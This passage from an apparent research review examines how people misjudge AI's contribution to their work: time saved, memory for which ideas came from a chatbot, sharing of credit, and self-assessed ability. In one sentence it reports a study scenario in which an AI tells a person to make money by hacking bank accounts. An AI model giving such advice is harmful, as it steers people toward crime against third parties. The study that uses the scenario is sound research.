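Workplace surveys also suggest that people can tell ease, enjoyment and speed apart. At JetBrains, employees' ratings of how agents affected their mental load were almost unrelated to the hours they reported saving (a correlation of 0.11). One wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired", a familiar complaint among people who supervise several agents. In the *Beyond the Commit* (2026) survey, 86% of 2,898 engineers were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Many evidently liked the tool without concluding that it saved them much time. Ease may still distort how long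 a particular job seems, but it is unlikely to explain the whole error.

### Which findings will last

METR's 2025 trial supports two separate claims, that AI saves little time and that people cannot tell how much time it saves. This evidence applies only to experienced developers using the tools of early 2025.

The evidence from 2026 mostly contradicts the claim that AI saves little time. METR's new estimates suggest a speedup and are probably too low. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the calculation. Outside programming, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*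 reports that doctors who used an AI scribe spent 73 seconds (28%) less on notes per patient, which would save about 24 minutes over a shift with 20 patients.

The results for very short tasks may hold for longer, even though GPT-4o is an old model. In the companion experiment, the model took only about 3 seconds to reply, and people spent the rest of the time writing prompts and dealing with the answers. A better model would not make it worth typing out a request to add 27 and 56, though an interface that needed no typing might make it worth asking.

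There is less new evidence on whether people can perceive the time AI saves them. METR knows of only one field experiment that compared measured and self-reported savings for the same people, its own 2025 trial. The 2026 studies of short tasks compared group averages, and METR's survey had no measured times to compare with people's answers.

Another attempt to check people's estimates had no reliable measure to compare them with. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with the coding agent Claude Code in January. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. METR divided this by the time each person had been active, counting only ten-minute periods in which they had typed a message. The calculated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and the highest was for someone who usually ran more than two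 agents at once. Several staff members also estimated their own speedup, and every estimate was lower than the calculated one. But the AI model probably overestimated the time without AI, so the staff's estimates may have been more accurate.

Still, people will probably continue to find it hard to judge how much time AI saves them, because they have to compare a job done with AI to one that never took place. Better models won't change that. They may even make the comparison harder, because developers who stop working without AI will have only an ageing memory of how long tasks used to take. The direction of the error could change, though. If AI speeds up work more than people expect, they will start to underestimate the time it saves them, as the programmers with Copilot did in 2022.

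## Remembering which ideas and sentences were one's own

A week after the charity employee hands in her rent report, a trustee asks which of its recommendations came from the chatbot. She remembers every recommendation, but that doesn't tell her where each one came from. Psychologists distinguish item memory, memory for the thing itself, from source memory, memory for where, when or how a person came by it. Source memory tests are generally harder than item memory tests, according to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, so she may well have forgotten which recommendations were the chatbot's.

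### How people infer where a memory came from

The main theory of source memory is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out in *Source Monitoring*. It holds that people infer a memory's origin from its features and from their beliefs about what different kinds of memories are like, rather than retrieving a stored label. In an encyclopedia entry with the same title, Johnson and Mitchell explain that memories of things seen or heard usually contain more detail about sights, sounds, time and place, while memories of things imagined contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. The employee will credit the chatbot if she remembers a recommendation appearing in the chat window, and herself if she remembers thinking about it on the bus and rejecting two earlier versions.

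People usually make these inferences quickly and without much thought, but they can also check them. For example, someone might vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recall that Frank was out of town. Mistakes are more common when two sources resemble each other, when the person's attention was divided, or when the person has little reason to be careful. Writing with a chatbot makes the sources very similar, because the user's sentences and the chatbot's share a document, a topic and a typeface.

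Effort can mislead people about who solved a problem. Preston and Wegner, in *The Eureka Error* (2007), had 26 students take turns solving anagrams with a supposed partner while squeezing a handgrip on cue. The students later claimed 10.5% of the partner's solutions as their own if they had squeezed during the problem and relaxed as the solution appeared, compared with 3% to 6% for other patterns of squeezing. Distraction doesn't explain the result, because students who squeezed throughout claimed the fewest. Preston and Wegner conclude that people take effort followed by relief as a sign that they have solved something. Someone who struggles with a paragraph, gives up and asks a chatbot may feel the same relief when a good version appears, although these experiments didn't involve AI.

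### Whose idea was it?

People generally remember what they produce themselves better than what they read, which is called the generation effect. For example, a student who fills in the gaps in "ALC-H-L" tends to remember the word better than one who sees it complete. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* cites an analysis of 86 studies that put the average advantage at 0.40 standard deviations. The advantage grows with the delay before the test, according to *Generation and the subjective feeling of "aha!" are independently related to learning*. It is about twice as large when the same people do both the producing and the reading, according to *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*.

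Most of this research used words or short phrases. *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?* used longer explanatory texts and found that text generation gave no advantage on one kind of recall test in any of its seven experiments, and a disadvantage in four.

People can remember an idea well and still misremember whose it was. Unconscious plagiarism is mistaking someone else's idea for one's own. In the standard experiment, which Brown and Murphy introduced in 1989, people take turns producing ideas in a group. Later they try to list only their own ideas, but they usually include a few of other people's.

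People are much more likely to remember someone else's idea as their own if they have worked on improving it. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012), students in groups of four thought of new uses for objects such as a brick. They then wrote three improvements to some of the ideas, pictured others, and did nothing further with a quarter of them. A week later they listed the ideas they thought they had originally come up with. Of the listed ideas that had been left alone, 15.6% were someone else's, compared with about 36% of those that had been improved. In a second experiment, on ideas for improving student life, the figures were 26.8% and about 41%. Picturing an idea had no such effect.

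These percentages understate the change, because improving ideas also helped students recall their own. In the first experiment, the average number of other people's ideas that a student claimed as their own rose from 0.26 to about 1.36.

Perfect and Stark's explanation is that improving an idea and having one both leave traces of mental work, and a week later people can't easily tell which work the traces came from. It made no difference whether the students improved an idea for their own use or for an older adult's, so the error doesn't seem to come from making the idea more personal. The pattern also stayed the same when Stark, Perfect and Newstead offered money for avoiding plagiarism (*When elaboration leads to appropriation*, 2005), so carelessness alone doesn't explain it.

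People also credit their own ideas to others. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) asked people who had worked in pairs to recall either their own ideas or their partner's. Participants listed their own ideas as their partner's (giving away) more often than they listed their partner's as their own (stealing). Hollins and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Perfect, Field and Jones (2009), in which giving away was the more common error for ideas that nobody had improved, while stealing was more common for ideas that the participant had improved.

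The generation effect predicts that someone writing with a chatbot will remember what she produced herself better than what the chatbot produced. The plagiarism research predicts that she will claim the chatbot's idea as her own if she wrote it up, because writing it up took work. She may credit the chatbot with her own idea if the chatbot wrote it up, because the words she remembers are the chatbot's. She should remember sources best when the idea and the wording came from the same source, since all the cues then indicate that source.

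### The chatbot experiment

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 184 adults in the US and UK, most of whom used AI at least several times a week. Each participant gave five ideas, of one to three keywords each, for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, for every other problem and worked alone on the rest. Then they wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot. The idea and the sentence could therefore each have come from either the participant or the chatbot.

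About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones, without the original keywords. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on that solution. If so, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory of their earlier work.

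The table gives the estimated chance of a right answer to each question.

| | Remembered working on it | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own sentence | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI idea, own sentence | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own idea, AI sentence | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI idea, AI sentence | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These estimates come from a statistical model. Zindulka and colleagues also report that participants answered correctly for 65.8% of ideas and 72.8% of sentences overall. The sentence figure is lower than all four sentence estimates in the table, which could happen if it counts forgotten solutions as errors.

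Participants were most likely to forget solutions that came entirely from the chatbot, as the generation effect predicts. The effect may be smaller for someone who always uses AI, since these participants worked both with and without it. Participants also said they remembered 39% of the unseen sentences on topics they had worked on, even though those sentences contained distinctive invented names, so a sense of having worked on something is weak evidence that one did.

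The most striking result is that participants recognised only 37.7% of the chatbot's ideas as the chatbot's when they had written the sentence themselves. Guessing would have given 50%. The same figures are easier to interpret as the share of ideas that participants called their own:

| | Participant wrote the sentence | AI wrote the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's idea | 92.4% | 64.0% |
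| AI's idea | 62.3% | 20.7% |

Participants had some memory of where the ideas came from. They claimed their own ideas more often than the chatbot's, by 30 or 43 points depending on who had written the sentence. But who had written the sentence affected their answers about as much, by 28 and 42 points. When they had written it themselves, they tended to credit themselves with the idea too, much as Perfect and Stark's students did with ideas they had improved.

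The source of the idea had much less influence on participants' answers about who wrote the sentence, changing them by only 9 to 13 points. The test may have contributed to this difference, because participants saw the sentence and had to work back to the idea.

### Why "95% lower odds" is easy to misread

Zindulka and colleagues report that the odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 95% lower when the idea came from AI and the participant wrote the sentence. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

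- own idea, own sentence: 92.4 ÷ 7.6 = 12.2
- AI idea, own sentence: 37.7 ÷ 62.3 = 0.61

Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 37.7%, a drop of 55 percentage points, or 59%. The odds fell from 12.2 to 0.61, which is an odds ratio of 0.05, or a drop of 95%. A reader who takes odds for probability will think that accuracy fell by 95%, to less than 5%.

Accuracy in naming a sentence's source fell from 91.5% to 79.0%, or by about one seventh, when the idea came from AI. The odds of a correct answer fell by 65%, which can make the memory loss seem more severe than it was. Odds and accuracy differ most when accuracy starts out high, because a few extra errors then lower the odds sharply.

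### How sure people were

Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from 0 ("very unsure") to 100 ("very sure"). For ideas, their confidence varied far less than their accuracy.

| | Right about the idea | Average confidence | Extra confidence when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own sentence | 92.4% | 85.2 | 10.6 |
| AI idea, own sentence | 37.7% | 80.0 | 0.8 |
| Own idea, AI sentence | 64.0% | 80.3 | 1.7 |
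| AI idea, AI sentence | 79.3% | 78.9 | 5.0 |

Participants were slightly less confident when AI had played a part, so they seem to have sensed that these cases were harder. But in the two mixed workflows, where AI supplied either the idea or the sentence and the participant supplied the other, they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The differences in confidence, 0.8 and 1.7 points, could easily be due to chance. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was zero for participants' own ideas in AI sentences and slightly negative (−0.09) for AI ideas in their own sentences. A writer who rechecks only the ideas she feels unsure about would miss most of these mistakes.

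Confidence was more useful for sentences. It was 5.5 to 11 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, depending on the workflow.

At the end, participants estimated what percentage of ideas and of sentences they had assigned correctly. Their estimates were too high by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences, relative to their actual scores. With a 12% overestimate, someone who scored 40 out of 60 would put her score at about 45. People who scored higher on sentences also tended to give higher estimates (a correlation of 0.25). For ideas the correlation was only 0.13 and could have been due to chance.

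These results don't show that AI made people overconfident about their memory. Each participant gave one estimate covering both their own ideas and the chatbot's, and no group worked entirely without AI. The scores also depended on whether participants correctly rejected the unseen sentences, which the question about "assigning" ideas did not clearly cover.

### Remembering and guessing

Some right answers must have been guesses. Zindulka and colleagues estimated how many with a multinomial processing tree, a model that splits each answer into steps and estimates the probability of each.

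In the first step, a participant recognises a solution she worked on, with probability 0.86. If she recognises it, she remembers the source of the idea with probability 0.39. If she doesn't remember the source, she guesses, and her guess is "AI" with probability 0.43 and "my own" with probability 0.57. Among recognised solutions, her chance of being right is therefore:

- for an AI idea: 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43 = 0.65
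- for her own idea: 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.57 = 0.74

In both cases she remembers the source only 39% of the time. She does better on her own ideas because, when she doesn't remember, she tends to guess that the idea was hers.

Users were more likely to remember the source of a sentence than of an idea, with a probability of 0.62, and when they guessed, they chose AI with a probability of 0.60. At those rates, a user would correctly attribute 85% of the AI's sentences and 77% of her own. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that a half-forgotten idea feels like one's own thought, while a fluent sentence feels like a chatbot's.

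The model fits the averages fairly well but not individual solutions. Participants' answers about an idea were closely linked to their answers about its sentence. A joint model couldn't reproduce this link, so the researchers modelled ideas and sentences separately. Even then, the checks showed that answers depended on the particular solution in ways the model couldn't capture. The researchers therefore advise treating the estimates as averages.

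The main result, which the averages hide, is that accuracy for AI ideas depended on who wrote the sentence. The model predicts 65% in both cases, but observed accuracy was 37.7% when participants wrote the sentence and 79.3% when the AI did. If participants had really remembered the source of 39% of the AI ideas in their own sentences, they could hardly have scored as low as 37.7%, even if every guess had been wrong. In that workflow they must have remembered fewer sources than average, or been led to form false memories, which the model doesn't allow for.

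The model supports Zindulka and colleagues' finding that people remember the source of a sentence better than the source of an idea. But it uses one probability of remembering the source for both AI ideas and people's own, so it can't show that AI weakened source memory. Their claim that the model validates their findings about AI is therefore too strong.

### Memory or style?

Participants may have answered partly by judging the prose. When asked about their strategies, 58% mentioned clues in the writing, such as tone, grammar or British spelling. One example in the paper, which a participant wrote without AI, begins "When there's resilient infrastructures, there are top and tough buildings". That participant could probably tell from the wording that a chatbot hadn't written it, even without remembering writing it.

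Zindulka and colleagues argue that style can't explain most of the result, since people in other studies identified AI text only 50% to 55% of the time, while their participants correctly identified who wrote 79% to 92% of sentences. But it is easier to tell a chatbot's writing from one's own than from a stranger's. Zindulka and colleagues also cite research in which frequent ChatGPT users were good at spotting AI text, and most of their own participants used AI often. If style did help, participants remembered who wrote the sentences less well than their scores suggest. Style may be harder to use as a clue when people have edited the chatbot's text or when the chatbot imitates their writing.

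### How far the result applies

In the AI condition, participants could paste text from the chatbot and delete parts of it but couldn't type their own, so it was clear which text came from the chatbot. Outside the laboratory, people rewrite chatbot sentences and ask chatbots to rework theirs, so a single sentence often contains wording from both. The research on improving ideas suggests that rewriting would lead people to claim more of the chatbot's work as their own, but the experiment didn't test this.

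Other features of the experiment probably made remembering harder than it usually is. In a single session of about 75 minutes, participants produced 40 short solutions to problems someone else had chosen, switching between working alone and using AI. The charity employee spent days on one report that matters to her, and she may remember that she always used the chatbot for the background section and never for the recommendations. That would help her identify her own work even if she had forgotten the individual sentences.

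Newer models might give different results from GPT-4.1 mini, which was a small model. Their ideas may be easier to remember, or their prose harder to distinguish from the user's own.

The experiment also had no group that worked with a human partner, so it can't show that people confuse their own ideas with a chatbot's more often than with a colleague's. Its figures aren't comparable with Perfect and Stark's, because their students had to recall ideas unprompted, whereas Zindulka and colleagues' participants had to give an answer about every solution they recognised. The students claimed as their own only about 11% of the other people's ideas that they had improved, while the participants claimed 62% of the AI ideas they had written up. Much of the "AI memory gap" may be an old problem that arises when working with anyone else, and chatbots may make it more common because they are always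 available to supply ideas.

### Declaring AI use from memory

Schools, journals and courts increasingly want to know how people used AI, and they may ask long after the work is done. Zindulka and colleagues give the examples of a journal that adopts a disclosure rule after an author has drafted a manuscript, and a court that asks a lawyer which parts of a months-old filing AI wrote. In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka calls it unrealistic to expect students to disclose the details of their AI use from memory.

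How unrealistic the rule is depends on what it requires. The experiment didn't test whether people remember using a chatbot at all, but that is much easier than remembering what it contributed. Listing the sentences that AI wrote is harder, though participants did fairly well after a week. Authors are most likely to make mistakes when listing the ideas that came from AI, especially ideas they wrote up themselves.

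At the experiment's error rates, if the employee had written up 20 of the chatbot's ideas for the rent report, a week later she would credit the chatbot with seven or eight of them and claim the other twelve or so as her own. If the chatbot had instead written up 20 of her ideas, she would credit it with about seven of them. So an honest declaration could give the chatbot too little credit or too much, and she would feel nearly as sure of her mistakes as of her right answers.

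A false declaration is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. The US Office of Research Integrity warns that even the most ethical authors can take other people's ideas without noticing. Stricter penalties might deter people who conceal what they remember, but they are unlikely to help those who misremember, since paying people to avoid the error didn't help in Stark and colleagues' experiment. Authors also have to judge how much credit each contribution deserves, which is difficult even with a complete record.

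People who misremember what they contributed may also misjudge their own ability. If the employee finds an error in the report and wrongly remembers it as hers, she may blame herself instead of the chatbot and trust her own judgement less. If she wrongly remembers a good idea as hers, she may underestimate how much she needs the chatbot.

Zindulka and colleagues recommend using AI for both ideas and wording or for neither. This would probably make declarations more accurate, but it could lead people to give a chatbot more of the work just to make its share easier to remember. Participants were also most likely to forget solutions that came entirely from AI. A better option is to record where ideas come from while working, either in notes or with a tool that logs this automatically. A rule that takes effect after the work is finished can't make anyone keep such a record, so authors without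 one may have to say they don't know where their ideas came from.

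## Judging one's share of the credit

The charity employee has to decide what counts as her contribution before she can say how much of the rent report was hers. It could be her share of the text, her share of the decisions, or the difference she made to the result.

Text is the easiest contribution to count. Researchers who study how translators correct machine drafts often use HTER, which divides the number of edits by the length of the corrected text. If an employee corrects two wrong figures in a 100-word paragraph from a chatbot, her HTER is 2%, even though her edits made the paragraph true. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a paper on writing audio descriptions of video, points out that measures of text also miss contributions beyond the written words.

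Judging credit by who made the decisions can give the opposite answer to judging it by who wrote the words. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, observes that a person may write every sentence of a piece whose angle came from an AI, or may have an AI write most of a text that only carries out the person's plan.

A single step can determine how much difference someone made. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) gives the example of mathematicians who develop most of a proof but use AI to get past one decisive obstacle. The AI may contribute very little of the text, but without its step there might be no theorem. The mathematicians can vouch for that step if they check it, but they still didn't find it. The paper recommends describing what each side did and naming any decisive contributions, without trying to attribute every line.

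According to research reviewed in *Who Shaped What?* (2026), people judge creative contributions by originality, effort and control as well as the amount of activity. Two people could therefore claim different shares of the same work without either of them misremembering or misjudging anything.

### One test score divided several ways

In the experiments with law-school admission questions, people working alone averaged 9.71 out of 20, people with ChatGPT averaged 13.31, and ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65. The people with ChatGPT chose all 20 final answers, so they contributed everything if contribution means making the decisions. If it means the effect on the score, then by a rough calculation ChatGPT added 3.60 points to what people scored alone, while people took 0.34 points off what ChatGPT scored alone.

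Those two differences don't add up to the joint score, so they can't serve as shares of it. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, produces shares that do. It imagines the parties joining the work one at a time, and averages the difference each makes over every possible order. For two parties, and assuming that nobody working scores zero, the shares are:

- person: ½ × (9.71 − 0.34) = 4.7
- AI: ½ × (13.65 + 3.60) = 8.6

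The person gets about 35% of the credit, but this depends heavily on the assumptions. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would get about 4 right, and one could reasonably exclude those 4 points before dividing the credit. The meaning of "the AI alone" matters more. ChatGPT scored 13.65 alone because the researchers gave it the questions. In an office, a chatbot usually produces nothing until someone gives it a task, so one could say that the AI alone scores zero.

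| Assumptions | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| No work scores 0; ChatGPT alone scores 13.65 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| Guessing scores 4; ChatGPT alone scores 13.65 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| No work scores 0; ChatGPT scores 0 unless someone uses it | 11.5 | 1.8 |

The person's share of the credit ranges from 29% to 86%, although the three scores are the same throughout.

This calculation is only an illustration based on group averages. The scores come from different people and from repeated runs of ChatGPT, and the figure of 9.71 is doubtful. Averages also hide what individuals did. Someone who corrected three of ChatGPT's errors and spoiled three of its right answers would get the same score as someone who copied everything. The calculation also leaves out effort, responsibility and the choice of what to work on. Participants had no such choice in the test, but it may be the employee's largest contribution to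 the rent report.

### Tracing decisions through a conversation

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoTrace, a program that estimates the user's and the AI's shares of the decisions from a conversation log. It uses language models for nearly every step.

CoTrace splits each message into small actions and labels each one as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither. It then identifies what the user and the AI were trying to produce and which requirements the result had to meet. Each requirement has to be something a reader could check with a yes or no, such as "include a rest stop after lunch". CoTrace scores the actions that led to each requirement, giving 4 or 5 points to those that directly introduced or changed it and 1 to 3 to those that only prompted it. It then adds up the points for the user and for the AI.

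For example, the chatbot might ask the charity employee whether she wants to compare rents with wages, and she might reply that the report must do so. Her instruction would get 5 points and the chatbot's question perhaps 2. If these were the only actions that shaped the requirement, her share would be 5/7, or 71%. A record of the final text wouldn't show the chatbot's question. But the researchers chose the weights, and nothing in the conversation proves that a suggestion is worth two fifths of an instruction.

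Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI models, which included GPT-4o and several versions of Gemini, accounted for 11–26% of the contribution to shaping goals, depending on the task, and 96–99% of the contribution to carrying them out. They rarely set the overall aim but had much more influence on the details. They created about 33% of the specific requirements in writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis.

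Many of the users' own requirements were also responses to something the AI had done. Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements that users had stated after some indirect influence from the AI. In 18 of them, the user was reacting to a draft, a plan or some background that the AI had supplied. The employee might make her own decision to ask for a shorter introduction, for example, but only because the chatbot wrote a long one.

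Users who give vague instructions leave more decisions to the AI. In simulations where a language model played the user, the assistant created 31% of the requirements under ordinary conditions and 70% when the simulated user was vague. However, the number of requirements in a session was practically uncorrelated with the quality of the result (−0.002), so making a large share of the decisions doesn't imply making a large difference to the outcome.

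One of the researchers checked 532 of CoTrace's labels from 37 conversations and accepted 97% of the goals, 92% of the requirements and 95% of the influence labels. This shows that what the program found was usually right, but the check didn't measure how much it missed. Ten users reviewed analyses of their own conversations and rated their agreement above 4 out of 5 on average. When Kim and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to 30% of the labels, people still ranked as the main shapers of goals in every trial.

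CoTrace's averages over hundreds of conversations are more trustworthy than the percentage it gives one user, because its estimates depend partly on which language model scores the influence. When other models did the scoring, their estimates of the user's share correlated with the original ones at 0.84 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet but only 0.63 for a small Llama model.

CoTrace's instructions also exclude one-off decisions and the content of the work from the list of requirements. One user, who had asked the chatbot for options and then picked among them, complained that "it doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items".

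### What users thought after seeing the trace

The ten users were students who had each used a chatbot to plan a day out for visiting parents. They rated their own and the chatbot's contributions from 1 to 5, looked through CoTrace's analysis of the conversation, and then rated the contributions again.

| Rating | Average change | Average size of change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Own part in carrying out the goal | −1.8 | 1.8 |
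| Chatbot's part in carrying out the goal | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Own part in shaping the goal | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot's part in shaping the goal | −0.4 | 1.6 |

Kim and colleagues write in their summary that the analysis shifted perceived contributions by nearly 2 points. That is how far people's ratings of their own part in carrying out the goal fell. The two columns match in the row for that rating, so nobody's rating rose.

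Some participants raised their ratings of how much the chatbot had shaped the goal and others lowered them, so the average fell only slightly. It fell even though several participants said they were surprised by how much the chatbot had decided without being asked.

Kim and colleagues interpret the shifts as evidence that users systematically misjudge their own AI-assisted work. The wording of the questions suggests that the largest shift may instead reflect a change in definition. The survey described carrying out the goal as "determining where to go or not to go", while CoTrace credits it to whoever drafts the text or provides the information. A student who had approved every stop on the itinerary could reasonably give herself a 4 by the survey's definition and then a 2 by CoTrace's, without correcting any mistake.

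The study also had no comparison group that reread the conversation without the scores. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may have anchored people's second ratings. The results are good evidence that people's sense of their contribution is easy to change, but much weaker evidence that it became more accurate.

People who agree about how someone used AI can still disagree about credit. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review how two other students had used a chatbot for an assignment. The reviewers described similar patterns of use, but one gave the first student 0 out of 100 and the other gave 100. After using CoTrace, both reviewers revised some of their ratings of how much the students had relied on the chatbot, but neither changed a grade.

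### Credit for the same work from a person or an AI

He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, tested whether people give an AI as much credit as a colleague for identical work. They asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing something at work with a partner. The partner was a colleague for half of them and an AI for the other half. Participants assigned credit for 17 contributions on a scale that the researchers converted to numbers, from −3 (the participant is the sole author) through 0 (equal authors) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

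| What the partner does | Colleague | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.15 | −2.74 |
| Adds new ideas | −0.79 | −1.03 |
| Writes as many paragraphs as the participant | −0.16 | −0.67 |
| Writes the full text when asked | +2.70 | +2.05 |
| Writes the full text without being asked | +2.04 | +2.48 |

The AI got less credit than the colleague for 15 of the 17 contributions, and 11 of those differences were statistically significant. The AI got more credit than the colleague for unrequested text, but that difference could have been due to chance, as could the difference for new ideas.

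Participants' explanations suggest why the AI usually got less credit. Some gave a colleague credit for effort, but nobody mentioned effort when judging the AI. Others said that a person has to prompt the AI, review its output and take responsibility for the result. One would keep some credit even for an article written mostly by AI, because "without my drive in the process" it would not exist. The last row of the Shapley table is based on the same assumption, with the AI scoring zero unless someone uses it. Whether the partner had acted on its own initiative mattered to 82% of those judging an AI and 62% of those judging a colleague.

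Some people object to giving AI credit at all. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), workers explained how much they wanted an AI co-worker to take responsibility for outcomes, share credit and manage conflict. In 59% of the explanations, they said accountability had to stay with people.

He and colleagues told participants exactly what each side had done, and the participants still gave the AI less credit, so these views aren't errors of self-assessment. The participants may have thought that credit should go to whoever is accountable. Researchers can separate such considerations by asking about each one. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), for instance, has separate questions about whom an outcome depended on, who was responsible, and who should be punished.

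### Signing text that feels like the AI's

People may also publicly claim authorship of work they privately believe the AI did. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner et al., 2023) showed this in two 2022 experiments with GPT-3, a much weaker model than current ones.

In the first study, 30 people produced postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and posted them on a website. They wrote one postcard themselves. For the other three, they edited up to 30 words of an AI draft, chose among three AI drafts, and accepted a single AI draft unchanged. On average, they felt that each of these three postcards belonged more to the AI than to them. But in the blank author field, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI on each of these cards, and most signed with their own name.

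In the second experiment, 96 people received two finished postcards, one supposedly from an AI and the other supposedly from a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though an AI had written both. This time participants chose the author from a menu that listed the AI. For the postcard presented as the AI's, 71 people named the AI, and for the one presented as Sasha's, 79 named a human ghostwriter. The menu probably explains much of the rise in credit to the AI from the first experiment, since it reminded people that they could credit an AI, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

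Draxler and colleagues conclude that people are more willing to leave an AI ghostwriter uncredited than a human one. The evidence is weaker than their reported test statistic of 31.9 suggests, because the net difference was eight people, which can't produce a value above 8 in that test. People did feel slightly more ownership of a postcard when they thought an AI had written it (0.21 standard deviations).

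People who signed the AI's postcards mostly knew that the AI had written them, so the ghostwriter effect isn't a failure of monitoring. A signature on a postcard may also mean "this greeting is from me" rather than "I wrote this".

At work, people may have stronger reasons to hide an AI's share. Ye discusses interviews that Xiao and colleagues conducted in Chinese newsrooms, where staff widely used AI to draft, summarise and translate. Journalists were often reluctant to talk about this use with colleagues, who might see it as a sign of laziness or weak editorial standards. People's statements about their AI use are therefore a poor measure of how much they believe they contributed themselves.

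Some researchers also worry about work that nobody can fully claim. Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Nobody Did This*, describe a worker who prompted the AI, then reviewed and accepted its output, but couldn't defend the ideas if challenged. They call the wider problem "contribution dissolution" and argue that a log can't solve it, because the boundary between the worker's ideas and the AI's may never have existed. This is plausible, but their paper is a proposal for a workshop and has no data on how often workers feel this way.

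### Overclaiming beside a person and beside an AI

People overestimated their share of joint work long before AI. In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), Ross and Sicoly asked 37 married couples how responsible each spouse was for 20 activities, such as cleaning the house. In most couples, the two spouses' estimates of their own shares added up to more than 100%. Spouses also overclaimed responsibility for bad things, such as causing arguments, so vanity can't be the full explanation. Ross and Sicoly argued that people remember their own contributions more easily than their partner's. In another experiment, former students gave their thesis supervisors more credit when the question drew their attention to what the supervisor had done.

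If two people's claimed shares of the credit add up to more than 100%, at least one of them is overclaiming, even if nobody knows the true shares. This check doesn't work with a chatbot, which has no experience of the work to compare with the user's, so researchers need a task where they already know who did what.

In Zindulka and colleagues' memory experiment, participants supplied half of the ideas and wrote half of the sentences themselves. Averaged over the four ways of working, they later claimed about 60% of the ideas and 50% of the sentences. They overclaimed ideas, as expected from Ross and Sicoly's results, but not wording. Although they claimed too many ideas on average, they often credited the chatbot with their own ideas if it had written them up.

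The law-school experiments show no sign of overclaiming. Applying the Shapley formula to participants' estimates of the three scores (11.61 for the person alone, 17.74 for ChatGPT alone and 16.50 together) gives the person 31% of the credit, slightly below the 35% calculated from the actual scores. Participants overestimated all three scores, so the errors largely cancelled out. But nobody asked them directly about their share, and their estimate for ChatGPT is unreliable.

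Other results suggest that people claim more credit when they work with an AI than when they work with a person. In He and colleagues' scenarios, participants who wrote as much as their partner kept only slightly more than half the credit when the partner was a colleague, but considerably more when it was an AI. However, this difference reflects what participants thought each side deserved rather than a mistake about how much each had contributed.

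AI therefore doesn't seem to reverse the error in general, but it may when it carries out the user's plan. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that people tend to see whoever carries out an action as its main cause. In one scenario, an AI told a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and participants thought the outcome depended more on the person than on the AI. Judgements about crimes may not carry over to credit for good work. If they do, someone who plans a project carefully and hands it to an AI agent may underrate her own part, because she remembers doing little of the work and can see how much the agent did.

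A direct test would have the same people work with a person and with an AI, then compare the credit they claimed with a record of each collaboration. Kim and colleagues came close, since their ten students also planned a trip with another person. But the students examined only the record of their chatbot conversation, so the study can't show whether they would have lowered their ratings as much after seeing what a human partner had done.

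## Judging what one can do without the AI

The charity's director liked the rent report and has asked the employee to run a training day, where she would answer questions about rents without a chatbot. Before she accepts, she has to judge how well she could do this on her own. She may overestimate her ability if she counts the chatbot's help as her own knowledge.

This could happen in two ways. She might mistake information she can look up for knowledge she holds. If she has always been able to get an explanation of the rent index from the chatbot within seconds, she may feel that she knows how it works, although she has never had to explain it herself. Or she might infer ability from a good result, reasoning that she must understand rents because her report pleased the director.

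The two explanations make different predictions. If people mistake access for knowledge, the error should depend on how easily they lose track of where an answer came from, and it could arise even when they find nothing useful. If people infer ability from results, telling them they did well should inflate their self-assessment even if they had no help.

### The search-engine experiments

The idea comes from research on search engines. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments. In the basic version, some participants looked up the answers to questions such as how a zip works, and others did not. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated fields, such as the weather or American history. Those who had searched rated themselves higher.

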